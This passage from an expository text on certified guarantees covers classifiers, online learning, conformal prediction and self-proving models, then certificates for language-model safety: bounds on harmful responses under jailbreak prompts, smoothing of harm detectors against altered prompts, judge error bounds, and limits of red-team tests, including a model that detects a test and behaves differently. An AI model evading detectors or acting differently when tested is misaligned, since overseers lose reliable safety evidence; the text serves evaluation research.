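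*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* avoids this search by building a similar property into the network. Whenever two inputs are within a distance ε of each other, the classifier must either give them the same label or abstain on at least one. To do this, the network turns the Lipschitz calculation described earlier into an extra score for abstaining. Suppose label j has the highest score, yⱼ, and moving the input by a distance r changes the score of any label i by at most Kᵢ × r. The score for abstaining is

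max [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × r ], over all labels i other than j.

The classifier abstains if the abstention score exceeds yⱼ. With scores of 2.3 and 0.9 and both constants equal to 1, the abstention score is 1.9 at r = 0.5, so the classifier answers. At r = 0.8 it is 2.5, so the classifier abstains.

Every answer therefore has a certificate at radius r. Two answered inputs no more than 2r apart must have the same label, because the point halfway between them is within r of both and the underlying network gives that point only one label. Setting r = ε/2 gives the required property for every pair of inputs, including foggy photographs and images that an attacker has altered.

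However, a classifier that always abstains or always gives the same label also has this property. The share of inputs that get a correct answer is still an average over a distribution. On MNIST, one of these networks correctly classified 63% of test images with a certified radius of 1.58. On images from another source, that share could fall to zero without violating the guarantee.

### Limiting mistakes on any sequence

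In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner finds out the correct label after each prediction. An attacker may choose every input. The halving algorithm starts with a list of N rules, one of which is always right. It predicts by majority vote and then removes every rule that was wrong.

Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so after M mistakes at most N/2ᴹ rules are left. The algorithm never crosses out the correct rule, so at least one always remains. Therefore

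M ≤ log₂ N.

The threshold classifiers from an earlier example give label 1 to every whole number from 0 to 99 below some cut-off and label 0 to the rest. There are 101 possible cut-offs, each defining one rule. Suppose the true cut-off is 70 and the first input is 50. Of the 101 rules, 51 give label 0 and 50 give label 1, so the algorithm predicts 0. The correct label is 1, which leaves 50 rules. Further mistakes would leave at most 25, 12, 6, 3 and finally 1. The algorithm therefore makes at most six mistakes, even on a sequence of a billion inputs.

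The test set attack fails against this learner because the learner discards every rule that led to a mistake, so resubmitting the same input does not repeat the mistake. But the bound does not limit when mistakes occur. All six could come at the start, or one could come much later on an input where a mistake is especially harmful.

If no rule is perfect, the learner can halve a rule's weight after each error instead of crossing it out, and predict by weighted vote. Each time the vote is wrong, rules with at least half the total weight lose half of it, so the total falls by at least a quarter. If the best rule makes m mistakes, its weight is still 2⁻ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. This gives

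M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N).

If there are 101 rules and the best one makes 100 mistakes, the learner makes at most 256. Choosing rules at random with suitable weights gives a better guarantee for long sequences. The learner's regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule. With N rules and T inputs, its expected regret can be kept to at most √(T ln N / 2). For 101 rules and a million inputs, this is about 1,500 mistakes, or 0.15% of inputs.

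Low regret is of little use if every rule the learner is compared with is bad. If even numbers have label 1 and odd numbers label 0, the best threshold rule mislabels 49% of the numbers from 0 to 99, so a learner with no regret could be wrong just as often.

Dropping the distribution can also make an easy problem impossible. Suppose the cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 1. An attacker can always present the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might still lie and label it the opposite of what the learner predicts. Half the range remains possible each time, so some cut-off fits every label so far, yet the learner is wrong on every input. The same cut-offs are easy to learn from independent examples because their VC dimension is 1.

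### Prediction sets that adjust over time

Conformal prediction can lose its coverage when the data change, because it sets its threshold on old calibration examples. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep adjusting the threshold as labels arrive. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 10%, and let αₜ be the rate that the method aims for at step t. If the prediction set misses the correct label, errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

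αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

To prove that coverage is right in the long run, they first show that αₜ cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the method outputs every possible label, so it cannot miss and αₜ must rise. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the method must miss and αₜ falls. Adding up all the updates shows that the total number of misses can never be far from α × T. For every sequence of T inputs and labels,

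| average miss rate − α | ≤ ( max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps the average miss rate could still be as high as 28%, but after 10,000 steps it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of how much share prices would vary. With a fixed α, coverage failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day's forecast independently had a 90% chance of success. They examined twelve shares, and the adaptive method did well on all of them. They displayed only four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them.

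The long-run guarantee is weak enough that the program from the previous section, which ignores the input and lists every label 90% of the time, would also satisfy it. If a series of unusually easy inputs pushed αₜ close to 1 and the data then changed suddenly, the method could miss more than 200 times in a row before its sets became large enough. As with ordinary conformal prediction, it could also miss every member of group B.

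*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise describes coverage averaged over the stream of data as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance, but turning these into bounds on coverage requires assuming that coverage changes smoothly as the method adjusts its target.

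These methods also need the correct label after each prediction. For share prices, it arrives the next day. For a medical scan, it may take months, and most images given to a deployed classifier never get one.

### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, a program can check an answer much more easily than it can find one. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, use this to separate trust in an answer from trust in the model that produced it. The model gives an answer y to an input x and then tries to convince a verifier, a program that people have written for the task. The verifier may put several questions to the model before it accepts or rejects. It must have two properties:

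- **Completeness:** some prover can convince the verifier of the correct answer to every input.
- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

Soundness holds even against a prover that knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. The probability s comes from the random choices made during the exchange, so unlike the model's success rate, it does not depend on how common the input is. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least β when the input x is drawn from a given distribution.

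They trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a proof consists of the two whole numbers −1 and 3, because

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer always fails one of the checks, so the soundness error s is zero. An answer of 12 fails because 12 does not divide 30, and an answer of 3 fails because no whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 add up to 3.

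The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus rewards when the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Of the last model's answers, 2.6% were correct but lacked a valid proof, so a user who relied on the verifier would reject them. On a different mix of numbers, the model might prove far fewer answers. The verifier would then reject more answers, but it would still accept no wrong ones.

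If s is above zero, the distribution can matter again. Suppose s is 1% and a model is wrong on every input from some new source. The verifier could accept 1% of the model's answers, and every accepted answer would be wrong. A user who kept asking for new answers until one passed would probably accept a wrong one within 100 tries. Repeating the check with fresh randomness solves this problem with little extra computation, since three independent checks reduce a 1% error to one in a million.

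The harder requirement is a sound verifier. Amit and colleagues note that interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of mathematically defined problems, but whether a photograph shows a cat has no such definition. Researchers can train a verifier instead, as in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). The paper's strongest guarantees cover any chain of reasoning, however misleading, but only for most problems from a given distribution. People can also check answers, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they make mistakes, whereas the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly.

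### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proof is the clearest case where a checker can replace trust in the author. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that people claim to prove it every year and are almost always wrong. Anyone who judged a new claim by that record would dismiss it.

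Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with no conventional paper. A program called a kernel confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

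A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, so the communities checked both the code's logic and what it proved. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement the year before. Experts could therefore examine it independently of the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly.

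Other checks tested for hidden assumptions and kernel faults. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems relied on and found no errors.

Readers can trust the result because they trust the formal statement, the axioms and the kernels. They don't need to follow the whole argument or know how often Claude's proofs are right, which would be an average over some collection of problems. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, dated two days after the release, still included thirteen steps as hypotheses without full proofs.

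### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | What the guarantee covers | What it requires | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a property over a region | Every input in the region, or every pair of nearby inputs | A formal property, and either a verifier that finishes in time or a network built to have the property | The property may be wrong or leave out dangerous cases, and a classifier that can abstain may rarely answer |
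| Learning from a sequence | The total number of mistakes or the average coverage, for any sequence | The correct label after each prediction and, for a useful mistake bound, a limited set of rules that includes a good one | Errors may come in long runs or fall on one group, and prediction sets may be too large to use |
| Checking each answer | Every input and every wrong answer, whatever model produced it | A task with a sound checker | The model may fail to produce a proof, the formal statement may be wrong, or the checker may have a bug |

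## Certificates for language models

Few requests to a language model have answers that a program can check with certainty. The model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random. A claim such as "this model rarely gives harmful answers" therefore averages over both the prompts and the random responses to each prompt. The model determines the distribution of responses to a given prompt, but nothing determines the distribution of prompts, because people can type anything and there is no natural population of prompts to sample.

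### The probability of harm from one prompt

Suppose a tester fixes one prompt and a rule that labels each response harmful or harmless. The tester can then bound the probability of a harmful response by generating many responses and using the same binomial bounds as for a test set. If none of the responses is harmful, the lower bound is zero, however many the tester generates.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained positive lower bounds on the probability of harm from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The summed probabilities of some harmful responses cannot exceed the total probability of harm, so the bound holds even if the search for those responses relies on imperfect hints. Their search favours partial responses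 whose internal representations in the network resemble those of known harmful ones.

In one experiment, a small Llama model received a request for the best ways to rob a bank. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling put the probability of a harmful answer between 0 and 10%, while the search proved that it was at least 1.3 in a million. A lower bound like this can reveal rare harm but can never show that a prompt is safe. It also depends on the rule for labelling answers as harmful. In another experiment, the rule was a list of forbidden words that included Scapy, a software package for network tasks, so a response that warned against hacking and then mentioned Scapy counted as harmful.

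*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response is acceptable. The program keeps a tree of partial responses and repeatedly extends the most probable one. When a response is complete, a rule labels it acceptable or not. Suppose at some point the finished acceptable responses have a total probability of 60%, the finished violations 25% and the unfinished responses 15%. The probability of an acceptable response must then be between 60% and 75%. These bounds have no sampling error because the program calculates the probabilities exactly instead of drawing responses at random.

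Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 90%. A prompt is certainly risky if the upper bound on that probability is below 90%, but with bounds of 85% and 95% it remains undecided. They prove that extending the most probable response first is the fastest way to resolve every response above a chosen probability. In a test of toxic text from Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER showed that 279 of 300 prompts were risky, while a program that sampled responses with the same maximum budget showed this for 34.

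BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt, but only because the researchers limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get. Its bounds apply to one decoding setting, meaning one rule for choosing tokens from those probabilities.

### From single prompts to a distribution

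Like a robustness certificate for an image, each of these bounds concerns one input and needs no distribution over inputs. To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues had to choose a distribution. They combined each of 32 to 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and gave every combination the same probability. They drew 300 prompts for each test, ran BEAVER on them and applied the exact binomial method to the number of risky ones. These are the results for five models at 95% confidence:

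| Test | What counts as a violation | Share of prompts that are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Giving an address from the Enron email collection | At least 42% for every model |
| Code | Writing code that matches a rule for insecure code | At least 27% for every model, and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Toxicity | Writing text that a classifier rates as toxic | At least 83% to 90% for three models, 14% and 26% for the others |

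Undecided prompts can leave wide bounds on the share of prompts that are risky. In the toxicity test of Qwen3-4B, 54 prompts were risky, 142 were safe and 104 were undecided. The binomial method gives lower bounds of 14% for the risky share of the distribution and 42% for the safe share, so the true risky share could be anywhere from 14% to 58%.

The privacy distribution contains at most 10,000 prompts, built from 50 basic requests. The 42% bound applies only to this set of prompts.

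Models that write out their reasoning before answering add another source of randomness. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts and ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow. When the code drafted in the reasoning was acceptable, the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another, so checking only the reasoning would have missed these violations.

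### A specification written out

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, created a programming language for describing prompt distributions exactly. One of their programs tests whether a model that can read images knows when a car should brake in the rain:

1. Choose at random between a barrier and an empty road ahead, using weights that the programmer sets.
2. Have a driving simulator draw the scene in heavy rain, as seen from the car.
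3. Show the model the picture and ask, "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?"
4. Count the answer as correct if it is "yes" with a barrier or "no" without one.
5. Repeat this 200 times independently and calculate an exact 95% interval for the probability of a correct answer.

They wrote similar programs for other questions and for clear weather. The table gives the intervals for two models:

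| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19% to 30% | 58% to 71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49% to 61% | 79% to 90% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89% to 96% | 50% to 62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78% to 88% | 3% to 10% |

A right turn is always possible in the test of right turns in rain, so Qwen2-VL's mistake is to advise against a turn that the car could make, though Chaudhary and colleagues describe the result as a critical safety failure. Both models also did better on the braking question in rain. Greater caution in rain would explain both patterns, and the researchers suggest this explanation for Qwen2-VL's refusals to turn. The scores would then depend heavily on the programmer's weights. On the braking question, a model that always answered "yes" would score 50% if half the scenes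 contained a barrier and 90% if nine in ten did.

A Lumos program can also run BEAVER on each prompt it draws. In ten privacy tests with 50 prompts each, the upper bound on the probability that Qwen-3 (4B) would keep an email address private averaged 76%, so the average chance of a leak was at least 24%. Sampling one response per prompt instead gave an interval of 94% to 99% for the same probability. Both methods should give the same average if the responses come from the same distribution. The difference probably comes from decoding, because BEAVER uses the model's raw probabilities and the sampled responses used the default settings. A certificate computed for one decoding setting can therefore be badly wrong for another.

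### Certificates for altered prompts

Some systems use a safety detector, a model that flags harmful requests, and attackers alter their prompts to get past it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts randomized smoothing to this problem. The method makes noisy copies of a prompt by hiding tokens or replacing them with random ones, then averages the detector's outputs over the copies.

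The calculation is simplest when the noise hides tokens. Suppose it hides each token with probability 0.9, and the detector flags 99% of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt. If an attacker changes d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability 0.9ᵈ, and the resulting copy could equally have come from the original prompt. In the worst case, the detector misses every copy that shows a changed token. The share of copies it flags is then still at least

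0.99 − (1 − 0.9ᵈ).

The guaranteed share of flagged copies is 52% when six tokens are changed and 47% when seven are. If the system blocks a prompt when the detector flags at least half the copies, the certificate covers any six changes. The worst case is harder to find with random replacements. Chen and colleagues treat it as a knapsack problem in which they choose a set of noisy texts for the detector to flag. The set must make up 99% of the copies of the original prompt and as small a share as possible of the copies of the altered one.

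On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, a smoothed detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a reserved region at the end of the prompt. Attacks on randomised defences in the same paper used 20-token endings.

As with images, smoothing requires running the detector on many noisy copies of each prompt. The detector also has to recognise a harmful request in damaged text; in the example, only about one token in ten is left. The radius does not measure false alarms, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have the largest radius possible. A paraphrase can change nearly every token, so a radius of two or six tokens offers little protection against it.

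### A short description of a safety judge

Developers also use language models to judge whether another model's responses are safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds such a judge's error rate using the examples it was trained on. A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a preference among possible models, chosen in advance, and is tighter for the more preferred ones. Lamb and colleagues prefer judges with short descriptions, as in Langford's refinement of the union bound.

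A judge that takes b bits to describe gets a share 2⁻ᵇ of the allowed failure probability δ. In its simplest form, the bound is

error rate ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ for all judges at once. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, but it also depends mainly on the number of bits per training example.

A judge can have billions of weights, so describing all of them would make the bound vacuous. Lamb and colleagues start from an existing judge and count only the changes made by further training. In their smallest version, training adjusts one number in each of the 32 layers of the model Llama-Guard-3-8B. At two bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. Sharing one 16-bit scaling factor across all the layers brings the total to 80 bits, compared with 576 if each layer had its own.

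The next table shows the allowance that the simple formula adds to the training error at 95% confidence, including a few bits to record the description's length. The two sample sizes match the smallest and largest benchmarks in the study. The shortest description that LoRA, a standard training method, produced on the largest benchmark was 800,000 bits.

| Length of description | 792 examples | 300,567 examples |
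|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 20 points | 1.0 point |
| 576 bits | 51 points | 2.6 points |
| 800,000 bits | Over 100 points | 96 points |

On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the certified error rate was 100% for all five judges with LoRA. With the shared scaling factor, it was between 16.9% and 22.6%, although measured error rates rose by 2.1 to 6.7 points. These bounds are close to the measured error, but a judge that may be wrong about one response in five is still unreliable for many purposes.

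The bound is valid only if the developers of the original judge did not train it on the same examples. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but the benchmarks are public, so overlap is possible.

They also state that each certificate covers one generator, the model whose responses the judge reads, with a fixed system prompt, decoding setting and prompt distribution. Changing any of these requires a new certificate. For a finished judge, this means measuring its errors on a labelled sample from the new distribution. Because that sample did not influence the judge, an ordinary test-set bound would also work, with no penalty for the length of the description. The certified distribution can include jailbreaks, but an attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak changes the distribution.

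### Using a threshold on a different task

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested what happens when an operator reuses a confidence threshold on a new task. Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence as a number. If the confidence reached the threshold, the answer stood; otherwise the question went to a person. Shen used 200 labelled questions per task to look for a threshold at which at most 20% of the answers that stood would be wrong. The exact binomial method, with a union bound over possible thresholds, certified this limit at 95% confidence.

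On ARC, a set of school science questions, only Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B received a certificate. Their error rates on new ARC questions were 8.1% and 10.8%. No model received a certificate at a limit of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. With 16 errors in 200 answers, an error rate of 8%, the upper bound is still about 12%.

Shen then applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions:

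| Model | Certified on ARC at 20% | Questions answered on TruthfulQA | Error rate on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | No | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | No | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | No | 14.4% | 50.6% |

Every model exceeded the 20% limit, by up to 30.6 points. The models that exceeded it by about 30 points had no ARC certificate, while the largest excess for a certified model was 10.8 points. Most models remained confident on TruthfulQA even though they were much less accurate, so almost all their wrong answers passed the threshold.

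Shen also found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions in the version of TruthfulQA used in the study. A program that always chose the first option would therefore have scored 100%, and the zero-failure rule would have given an upper bound of 0.4% on its error rate. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%.

### What a clean safety test shows

In a red-team test, people or programs try to provoke harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about a model in use from such a test:

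- The test is large enough to detect harm at the rate that matters.
- The test prompts represent the prompts the model will receive.
- The model's good behaviour extends beyond the particular wordings in the test.

On the first condition, Kaur finds that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57% at 95% confidence. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass this test only 0.5% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time. These figures assume independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain variations on the same templates. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

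Testers also need to state what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. This gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot work out the harm rate per response, which matters more to users.

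For the second condition, Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. Harmful requests differ from ordinary conversation, as expected, and Kaur acknowledges that the result does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, for which there seems to be no large public collection. Without some assumption connecting the test prompts to the real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on harm in use, as in the earlier example of a car tested on roads without snow.

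On the third condition, other researchers have found that models may answer a request they normally refuse if someone puts it in the past tense, translates it, encodes it or presents it as role-play.

Skilled testers often adapt each prompt to the last response, so their prompts are not independent draws from any distribution. Kaur counts a whole campaign of such prompts as one trial. Suppose a campaign would provoke harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with a safe model. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, none of them provoking harm, to favour a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1% as strongly. The 90% and 10% rates are invented, and estimating real ones would require reference models whose safety is already known. The estimates could also mislead if the model under test detects the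 test and behaves differently.

### Who chooses the prompts

In all this work, the test designer chooses the prompt distribution, and that choice can change the result as much as the model does. If Wadhwa and colleagues had added one harmless prompt for every hostile one, and none of the added prompts had been risky, a risky share of 42% would have fallen to 21%.

Kaur proposes that developers publish the categories of harm, the sampling method and the criteria for passing before testing. This would stop them from choosing a favourable distribution after seeing the results, but would not make the distribution representative. Kaur also wants independent bodies to keep hidden collections of prompts and to judge whether a test's design supports the claim made from it.

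For claims about ordinary use, a random sample of logged prompts is the easiest choice to defend, but it can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet, and it becomes outdated as users change. If the distribution is specified in a language like Lumos, critics can see the prompt weights, change them and rerun the test. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone adopting a model recalculate its certified figures for the prompts they expect to serve.

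Testers do not have to agree on weights if they report results separately for each kind of prompt, as with coverage for named groups. These results still leave out any kind of prompt the testers did not think of.

The choice of distribution matters less when a certificate shows that a model is unsafe. If at least 42% of the prompts on a list are risky, an attacker drawing from it at random needs at most 2.4 tries on average to find a risky one, whatever other people type. If only 1% were risky, that would offer little reassurance, because the same attacker would still need only about 100 tries.
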